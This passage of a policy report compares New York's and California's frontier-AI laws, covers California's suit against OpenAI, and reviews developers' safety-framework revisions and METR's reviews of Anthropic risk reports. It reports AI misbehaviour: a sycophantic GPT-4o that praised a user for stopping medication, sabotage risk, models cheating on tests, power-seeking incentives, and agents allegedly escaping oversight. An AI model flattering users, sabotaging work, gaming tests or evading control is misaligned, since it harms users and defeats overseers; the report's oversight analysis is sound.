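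New York's final law still goes further than California's in several ways. Large developers must describe their frameworks "in detail." They can change the three-month schedule for internal-risk summaries only if the state agrees. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the summaries and incident reports, and may share both with other government bodies. California's power to share covers incident and employee reports but not internal-risk summaries.

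The new office will also publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but the published list will leave out the contact details. A company must file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and the office can fine it $1,000 for each day without one. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

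This register will list companies. A researcher could use it to check whether every listed company had published a framework, and could easily notice if a well-known developer was missing. But the statement covers the company rather than its models, so nobody will learn from it that a model has changed.

The office could fill some of the gaps by regulation. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, and the Act specifically mentions having developers send it their frameworks. The law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists this power among the office's main features. DWT notes that California's law gives its agency no comparable authority.

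### Enforcement and federal opposition

In an early public accusation under SB 53, the AI watchdog group The Midas Project claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had in effect classified the model as good enough at coding that it could help cause significant cyber harm, and the group argued that the company's framework called for more than OpenAI had done.

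Outsiders could make this accusation without confidential material because SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a framework and follow it. Proving it would be harder, because investigators would probably need internal records to know which safeguards OpenAI had in place and how well they worked.

The Hugging Face attack led to a more serious confrontation between California and OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The department's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

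The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition law can also cover business practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 might still be relevant to the case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. This allegation resembles a violation of SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reported that the suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. A court has yet to decide whether the allegations are true.

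The case also suggests that confidential records can be hard to get with a subpoena. The complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications." SB 53's redaction clause applies only to documents that a developer publishes, so a company can't use it to withhold text from the Attorney General. A company may have other grounds, such as legal privilege, and a dispute about them can take months. New York's December text would have let officials get the safety plan just by asking, but not incident records like these.

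In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard." DWT thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. That month, Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected to a related Federal Communications Commission plan to override state AI laws. There is no sign so far of a federal lawsuit against SB 53.

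Congress could do more than the agencies, because a federal statute can override state law. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal rules. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so such a statute could end California's redaction and retention rules, and nothing would replace them unless Congress wrote its own.

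## How much change developers' own accounts leave out

Most of the rules described so far rely on developers to describe their own changes, so the public record depends on how accurate and complete those descriptions are. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and presented it as an improvement in the release notes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of companies' written safety policies and found that developers' own accounts did not clearly identify about two thirds of the material changes.

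### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations "toward productive outcomes."

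The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an analysis of model updates, cites a CNN report about a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication. The chatbot replied, "I am so proud of you." By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began withdrawing the update the next day.

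A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described what the company had known beforehand. Its automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests they ran before release measured it. The company released the new version because it trusted the positive results over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

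OpenAI also described a training change that the release note had left out. The company had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

Although OpenAI could not have disclosed a level of sycophancy it had not measured, it could have told users about the new training signal and the testers' doubts. Either would have given outsiders a reason to look for problems. Changes in behavior are harder to describe than new features. In an August 2024 release note, OpenAI wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the model's responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was "an ongoing area of research."

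After the withdrawal, OpenAI admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce all updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates, as it already did for major launches.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI has only partly kept these commitments. About five weeks later, it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model that it had deployed less than a week earlier, because its monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The model release notes have no entry for the deployment, so their readers learned of the update only when OpenAI reversed it.

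OpenAI now announces many small changes. In March 2026, for example, it told users that it had reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in one model's answers. Other announcements come late. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning on two settings, and accidentally lowered it on a third, the one for extended reasoning. It disclosed this in an entry dated 4 February, 25 days later, when it corrected the mistake.

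OpenAI also spreads model news over several pages. In August 2026, it compared a new model with a "June Update" of GPT-5.5 Instant, but its model release notes have no entry for June. OpenAI may have announced that update elsewhere, since it put the August update in its *ChatGPT release notes* but, as of late August, not in the model release notes.

OpenAI has done less to keep its promise to explain limitations. It included a section on limitations in two entries from June 2025, and in one it warned of odd sounds resembling advertisements in voice conversations. None of the 2026 entries for model updates on the same page has such a section. In the August 2026 note in the ChatGPT release notes, OpenAI told paying users that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol had "more reliable facts, more focused answers," and a slider for choosing how much thought goes into a response, but it did not mention any drawbacks.

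In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a safety report published the same day, OpenAI disclosed that the new model did worse than its predecessor on a self-harm test, by a statistically significant margin. In this test, simulated users hold long and deliberately difficult conversations with the model, and OpenAI measures the share of its replies that comply with the company's safety policy. OpenAI added that its experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, and that it would investigate why the two results differed. The company had also relied on reassuring results from real users in April 2025, and they had misled it, but this time it at least published the conflicting evidence.

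OpenAI now publishes such reports for many incremental updates. Its *Deployment safety* page lists one for an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna, for example. Sometimes the reports come out after the update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out 24 days after the company deployed the update it covers, which changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Researchers who follow these reports can learn much more about updates than they could in early 2025. A parent who checked only the August release note would not have known about the self-harm result.

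### What developers' changelogs emphasize

The Future Society, a nonprofit, looked at a broader set of updates in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*. The analysis covers 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. It appeared on OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but gives its authors' views rather than the OECD's.

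Only 4.8% of the updates, or about seven, focused on improving safety and security measures. In the analysis, 61.1% were classed as potentially raising systemic risk because they added features, made the model more capable or brought it to more users. This category is broad, and an update in it did not necessarily make anything more dangerous. However, many updates did change what the models could do. Updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than their first releases.

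The Future Society recommends standard public documentation for every model change and a full risk assessment for updates that expand a model's capabilities, features or reach. Minor improvements would need only a simplified assessment, or none.

These figures come from developers' own changelogs, so they exclude updates that nobody announced and depend on how developers described the rest. For example, anyone who classified the GPT-4o update from its release note alone would have recorded it as an improvement. Finding out what an account omits requires independent evidence of what changed. Outsiders can get this for a written policy by comparing the old and new texts, but for a model they need to test both versions side by side, which they can rarely do after the developer withdraws the old one.

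### How Zhu measured silent changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that published one following the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. California's law requires frameworks of this kind. For each new version, Zhu also collected the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement.

Only seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Zhu formed twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these and traced 710 commitments across them. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so "we may consult outside experts" counts. Developers had published some account of the changes in eight of the pairs. The other four pairs came from xAI, which had published no account of its changes.

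A change to a commitment is material if it alters the commitment's scope, the threshold or event that triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or the consequence it requires. Replacing "will" with "aim to" is material, but rewording a promise without changing its strength is not. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, unlike dropping one introduced by "for example", because the "including" list defines what the commitment covers.

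Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The answers differ, as three real cases show.

Meta had promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. The new version of that commitment allows release if safeguards bring the risk down. Meta announced the change in the changelog, where the measure goes from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

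Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations." This only partially announces the change, because readers learn that the timing changed but not that the discussions may now be half as frequent.

OpenAI had promised that when it released models, it would "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version of the document contains only a clause on outside evaluation that leaves the decision to OpenAI. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the change.

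If a revision contains M material changes, of which P are partially announced and S are silent, its silent revision rate has two forms:

- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

A partial announcement is counted as silence under the strict rate but not under the lenient rate. The difference between the two rates, P / M, is the share of changes that a reader could locate only roughly. By the same standard, OpenAI's April 2025 release note would be at best a partial announcement, because it described GPT-4o as responding differently but did not mention that the model had become more flattering.

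### One revision worked through

A redline is a copy of a document that marks every insertion and deletion. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes redlines of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In addition to the twelve pairs, Zhu traced one redlined revision in full, from version 3.0 to version 3.1 in April 2026. Of its 61 commitments, 56 kept their substance, four became weaker and one was new. The redline marks all five of these material changes, so both rates are 0 / 5, or 0%.

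Anthropic also described the revision in two pieces of prose, an entry in its version history and a changelog inside the document. Readers who had only these would have learned of three of the changes. The changelog also touched on a fourth, about how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but did not explain which way it had moved. Neither text mentioned the fifth, which altered the comparison that determines when a risk report must cover an internal model. With the redline set aside, P is 1 and S is 1:

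- strict rate = (1 + 1) / 5 = 40%
- lenient rate = 1 / 5 = 20%

Five changes are too few to generalize from. The strict rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 77%, using Zhu's method. The redline also scores zero by definition, because it shows every edit. Readers still had to work out what the edits meant. Six of the redline's 15 marked passages were purely editorial, and no text from Anthropic explained whether the two changes missing or unclear in the prose had strengthened or weakened the policy.

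### What the comparisons found

The eight revisions with a published account contained 392 material changes. Developers clearly announced 140 of them, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and unmentioned changes, is 252 / 392, or 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate, which counts only unmentioned changes, is 118 / 392, or 30% (95% confidence interval 26% to 35%).

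| Revision | Form of account | Items in the account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
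| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | List | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | Narrative | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

A partial announcement can give readers the wrong impression. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions, but the one for models that speed up AI research no longer gives a figure for the speedup. The old version described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates," while the new one refers only to "historical rates."

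Long accounts were not much more complete than short ones. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long. In it, the company explained in detail why it had given up its commitment to pause development unilaterally, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. On the strict reading, the account left out 58 of the revision's 86 material changes.

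Zhu also found nine cases in which a company replaced a document without changing its version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as corrected spelling, but Meta's replacement contained two material changes. One removed the words "match or" from the framework's statement of scope, so it no longer referred to models that only equal the most advanced ones. Two people who downloaded "version 1.1" a few weeks apart could have had different policies without knowing it.

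### Weaker commitments and how developers describe them

Excluding new commitments, Zhu traced 306 material changes across all twelve pairs, including xAI's. Of these, 230, or 75%, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out, so no single company accounts for the result. Zhu counted changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect but weakened it in another as weakening it. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%.

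The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments that developers added to their frameworks. If it included them, weakenings would be just under half of all material changes. But a new commitment does not necessarily make up for a lost one. A promise to publish more reports, for example, is a poor substitute for a promise not to release a dangerous model.

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers therefore left out the two kinds of change about equally often, but they were more likely to be vague about a weakening, naming the subject without explaining that the commitment had become looser.

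The evidence for this pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. Zhu's test puts the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at about 2%, but it assumes that changes are independent. Changes in the same revision are not, because they share an author and an account. If each revision is counted once instead, developers' accounts left out a larger share of weakenings than of strengthenings in seven of eight. If there were no real tendency either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Some of these comparisons also rest on very few changes. OpenAI's revision, for example, contained only two strengthenings.

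Zhu considers two explanations from research on organizations. The first is that people who write a changelog may record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest. This would explain why accounts are incomplete, but not why they are vaguer about weakenings. The second is that organizations tend to present themselves well to outsiders, which would explain the added vagueness. Neither explanation requires anyone to have hidden a change on purpose, and Zhu does not accuse the companies of doing so.

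### How reliable the figures are

Language models did much of the classification. Anthropic's Claude made a first pass over all 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed 244 individually. Zhu accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one. No other person classified the changes independently, and Zhu had also written the rules and formed the hypothesis. Anthropic is one of the companies in the study, and its two revisions account for 42% of the 392 changes.

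Zhu then had Claude repeat the first pass three times and re-examined the 249 commitments for which any run's result differed from the earlier decision. This cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mostly because many changes moved from "silent" to "partially announced." The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because both categories count as silent under the strict measure.

Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50. They agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material but less well on how clearly the developer had announced them. Agreement on clarity was 0.59 for one model and 0.60 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced, which affects the strict rate. Even so, the models' strict rates for the sample were 52%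 and 55%, against 58% under Zhu's classification. The finding that accounts leave about half or more of the changes unclear looks solid, although the exact percentages don't look reliable.

The rates also depend on how finely the researcher divides a policy into commitments. If a changelog clearly describes only one of four changes in a section, the other three count as silent, even though a reader of the changelog would know to look at that section. Zhu recalculated the results by section, treating a section as announced if the account clearly identified any change in it. The strict rate then falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. If a section instead counts as silent when most of its changes are silent, the strict rate is 58%.

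Eight revisions are also too few to say much about why some accounts are better than others. No comparable study exists of other regulated documents, such as bank policies or drug labels, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high.

### Why a list of changes is more useful than a justification

California requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to explain why it revised the framework, but not what it revised. Microsoft gave a reason when it cited regulatory obligations, but readers couldn't tell whether the discussions would become more or less frequent. Microsoft could have written "We will discuss improvements at least every twelve months instead of every six" with no more effort. Zhu found no sign that California's rule had made accounts more complete. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it, though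 these groups are too small to show what effect the law had.

A list doesn't help much if its entries are too general. Accounts in list form had a strict rate of 61%, against 70% for narratives, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Revisions whose accounts contained more separate items tended to have lower rates, but this relationship nearly disappears when the number of items is divided by the number of changes to be covered. Microsoft published six items for 21 material changes and had the highest rate. The best of the eight accounts, for DeepMind's version 3.1, clearly identified 14 of 27 changes.

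The case for detailed lists therefore rests less on these statistics than on readers' ability to check the lists. Nobody can check a general statement such as "we clarified our safeguards" against the text. If a developer lists each change with the old and new wording, a reader can confirm every entry and look for missing ones. Zhu proposes a legal duty for developers to list every material change to a commitment, and its direction, in a form that readers can check. A redline would be enough.

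A redline and a list work best together. Software can produce a redline in seconds, and it leaves nothing out, but important edits can be hard to spot among minor corrections. A list points readers to the important changes, but the developer chooses which ones to include. Readers can check the list against the redline. The usual reasons for confidentiality hardly apply, because a comparison of two public documents reveals no trade secrets or security flaws.

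Checking a developer's account of its changes requires the old document to stay public. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework with a changelog covering four versions, but when Zhu collected the documents, the company had withdrawn the first three. Readers could see what Anthropic said it had changed but could not verify it. An auditor in that position can only check the company against its current promises, and may not know that an earlier version was stricter.

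The EU's AI Office is better placed, because companies that signed the EU's code send it every framework update. It could calculate silent revision rates for all of them without any new legal power. Lists would be harder to write for model updates, since a developer may not know every way the model's behavior has changed. But it does know which parts it altered. In April 2025, OpenAI could have listed the new training signal even though it had not foreseen the flattery.

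## METR's reviews of redacted risk reports, October 2025 to October 2026

Outsiders can find unannounced changes by comparing a developer's public documents, but they need confidential access to see evidence the developer never published. Between October 2025 and October 2026, METR reviewed four of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company presents its case about how dangerous its models are. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but it grew more critical of the evidence. Some of the unpublished material it saw changed its assessment.

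### METR and its terms of access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, for example by measuring the length of the software tasks they can complete. It has piloted risk assessments with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large developers, which have given it access to their models for its research. METR also gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, but its reviews of Anthropic's reports are a private arrangement. Anthropic chose METR and agreed the terms with it, and METR is not an accredited reviewer.

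Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing everything. Anthropic wants evaluators to read the withheld material and publish their reasoning about the risks.

The terms differed from one review to the next.

| Review | What METR could read | What the company could do to METR's text | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
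| October 2025: pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, answers to questions | Check it before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing |
| March 2026: report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Redact it or veto publication | METR reworded one point |
| February to March 2026: pilot with four companies | Internal models with their raw reasoning, other confidential information | Redact the company's own information, or leave the pilot before approving any | Companies removed some supporting details |
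| May 2026: report section on automated research | Confidential supplement, answers to questions, material from the March review | Redact it or veto publication | Nothing |
| October 2026: report section on misalignment | Internal version of the report only | Redact it or veto publication | No redactions |

### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic wrote the pilot report as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately spoil the safety research it is helping with.

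METR began its official review on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the risk report with the proposed redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples from earlier tests of the models' behavior. It saw the evidence Anthropic used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, which had tested an early version of the model.

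Even an unredacted report contains only what the company chose to include, so METR gave Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on and asked whether the company could confirm each one. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that METR could see the model's raw reasoning instead of a summary. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR published the assumptions but could not publish the answers.

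METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic openly asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is weak support for ten answers, especially since a single employee is unlikely to know everything about how a large company trains its models.

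Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read this text for signs of bad intentions. The text is less trustworthy if training has rewarded or punished what the model writes there. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure on its models had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who could read documents but not ask questions might have accepted the first answer.

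Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Effective compute combines raw computing power with improvements in how efficiently a developer uses it. METR learned how Anthropic had made the estimates but could not directly verify them.

Before METR could publish its review, Anthropic checked it under a nondisclosure agreement. Both sides informally understood that the check was to catch leaks of confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic made no changes to the review. While both documents were in draft, METR's objections had fallen from 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic revised its report. The published review gives these totals but does not list the objections removed during drafting.

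### Four tests for a redaction

In March 2026 METR published its review of a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version and marked each removal with a footnote. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judges the redactions by the same four tests METR used in the pilot.

| Test | Question | METR's answer for the five passages |
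|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did the developer remove, and how much? | Five passages, all marked |
| Justification | Does the developer's public reason fit the removed text? | Mostly, with reservations about two labels |
| Balance | Do the developer's legitimate interests outweigh the public's interest in reading the text? | Yes, though part of one passage could be public at little cost |
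| Materiality | Does the removed text matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | It had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

The tests can lead to different conclusions about the same passage. In the refusal example, suppose the developer removes the 100 harmful answers and cites public safety. The removal is easy to describe, the reason fits, and publication would do more harm than good. But if a reviewer reads the answers and finds that 30 are usable instructions for an attack, the redaction is highly material. The public shouldn't see the answers, but it needs to know that they changed the reviewer's view.

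Anthropic labeled four of its five redactions "intellectual property protection." METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR leniently called the labels appropriate anyway, because most of the passages did contain intellectual property. The difference between intellectual property and commercial sensitivity could matter under a law such as California's, which lets developers redact to protect trade secrets but does not list commercial sensitivity as a separate ground.

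The fifth label was "public safety reasons," but METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons." Operational security usually means protecting an organization's own activities and defenses. A reader who saw only Anthropic's label might have thought the passage was redacted just to protect the public, when the company also had its own interest in keeping it secret.

On balance, METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It did not say which passage Anthropic could partly publish. Readers therefore know that Anthropic withheld slightly more than METR considered necessary, but they can't tell what kind of information this was or request that specific passage.

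Taken literally, METR's fourth test covers only redactions that matter to its disagreements with a report, not a redacted passage that persuaded METR to agree. METR interpreted the test more broadly in the pilot, where the redacted material included estimates of effective compute and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. These supported METR's view that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor and that the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1. METR called these the only redactions material to its assessment, but agreed that Anthropic should withhold them.

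At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public pilot report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, and added some details about the difference between the two models. Readers could then see where METR had relied on hidden evidence, but they still had to trust an estimate that they couldn't see and that METR couldn't directly verify.

California's law does not require any outsider to compare a developer's explanation of a redaction with the removed text. METR did this for Anthropic and made small corrections to the labels that it could not have made from the public version alone.

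### What private correspondence changed

Besides reading the five redacted passages, METR asked Anthropic for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points. Anthropic's answers affected METR's review more visibly than the redacted passages did, and most of those answers never appeared in the risk report.

METR graded its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change a report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue probably does overturn it. METR marked the objections it had dropped or downgraded because of something Anthropic told it privately.

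One objection that METR downgraded was about training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practices and receives automatic scores. If an environment gives high scores for gaining power or resources, the model might learn to seek them elsewhere. Anthropic had scanned its environments for such incentives. METR at first considered the published information about the scan inadequate and recorded a significant issue. Anthropic then privately supplied more information about the results, a human review and some additional scans, and METR reduced the issue to a minor one.

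Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. The failures might not have been random, because an unusual environment could be both harder to scan and more likely to contain a bad incentive. Anthropic had done a basic human review to see whether the unscanned environments looked more worrying than the others. METR wrote that this review substantially reduced its uncertainty, though some remained.

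Readers know about the 4% because METR mentioned it in its review. They don't know how many environments Anthropic had, how many of the unscanned ones its staff looked at, or what the staff looked for. METR's downgrade may have been justified, but readers can't check that themselves.

METR dropped two other objections entirely. It had wanted further analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, but withdrew this objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause. The review does not include the explanation. METR had also suggested that Anthropic examine transcripts of tests in which the model cheated, to see whether it discussed the cheating in its written reasoning. Anthropic replied in writing that the model generally did. The review mentions only this reply and does not say whether METR read the transcripts.

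In private answers to METR, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in one of its experiments and said that Opus 4.6 would probably have scored lower on a worrying ability than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic's report also relied on the similarity between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which the company considered well behaved. METR doubted this argument because private information about the changes in scale and training suggested they might be large enough that Opus 4.5's good behavior provided no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. When Anthropic checked the review before publication, METR reworded this objection to reveal less about the changes. METR counted the rewording as the only redaction and said none of its major conclusions depended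 on the removed information.

METR did not apply its four tests to the correspondence. It wrote that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to include or exclude each piece of information the company had shared privately. A fact that appears only in a Slack message needs no redaction, footnote or justification, even if it leads the reviewer to withdraw an objection.

Anthropic also revised the risk report itself in response to METR's comments. It shared the first draft on 11 February and a new version on 3 March, and METR published a review of each. The second review omits two significant issues, six minor ones and another that private correspondence had already resolved. METR (2026) recommends reading the first review, because it assesses the report as METR originally received it. An appendix to the second review lists every objection that METR removed. Readers can follow METR's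 changes of mind in more detail than in the pilot, and much more reliably than they can follow changes to most developers' safety policies.

Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it hoped to limit future checks to redactions. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could have asked why if no review had appeared.

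### The May 2026 review: right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR's next review covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, on the risk of AI automating research and development. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show what it was unable to do and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

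The section contained no redactions, but it relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists internal test suites, internal monitoring for faster progress, and the survey, whose results Anthropic had only summarized. METR received the survey questions in a confidential supplement. METR again did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

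The key question was whether, with modest improvements to the tools around it, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely," defined as a chance below 50%, so Anthropic would have got the same result whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or 1%. An estimate of 40% would be alarming in an argument that a risk is very low.

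The survey may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months." METR had also found in earlier research that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work. METR was able to publish these criticisms, including parts of the questionnaire, without redactions, so in this case confidential access gave the public more evidence as well as a reviewer's opinion of it.

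METR also found a counting error that its own March review had repeated. Anthropic had reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Five participants had at first given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic had asked them to clarify. METR wrote in March that all five had then changed their answers. While preparing the May review, it learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question.

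METR (2026) called this a significant issue, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly. The difference is small, but METR had missed it in March despite its access to confidential material. In May it still had only Anthropic's summaries of the follow-up conversations. It saw no reason to think the company had strongly pressured the employees, but it could not read the messages to check.

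METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. Anthropic's private answers helped but weren't enough to persuade it. METR was persuaded largely by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

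METR wrote that without outside evidence from public use, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have classified some of its objections as critical. A summary that said only "METR agreed with Anthropic" would therefore have been accurate but seriously misleading. Public use can't provide the same reassurance about a model that is unreleased or used only inside the company.

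METR again published two versions of its review. In the updated one, it withdrew the objection about the missing answer because it expected Anthropic to correct the public report. It then recorded no problems with how Anthropic presented the available evidence. Anthropic had not yet published the correction, and METR recommended that readers use the original review.

### The terms of the four-company pilot

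METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the companies' internal use of AI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Unlike the other reviews, it did not start from a developer's document. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential information could be made public, and then wrote a public report on all four.

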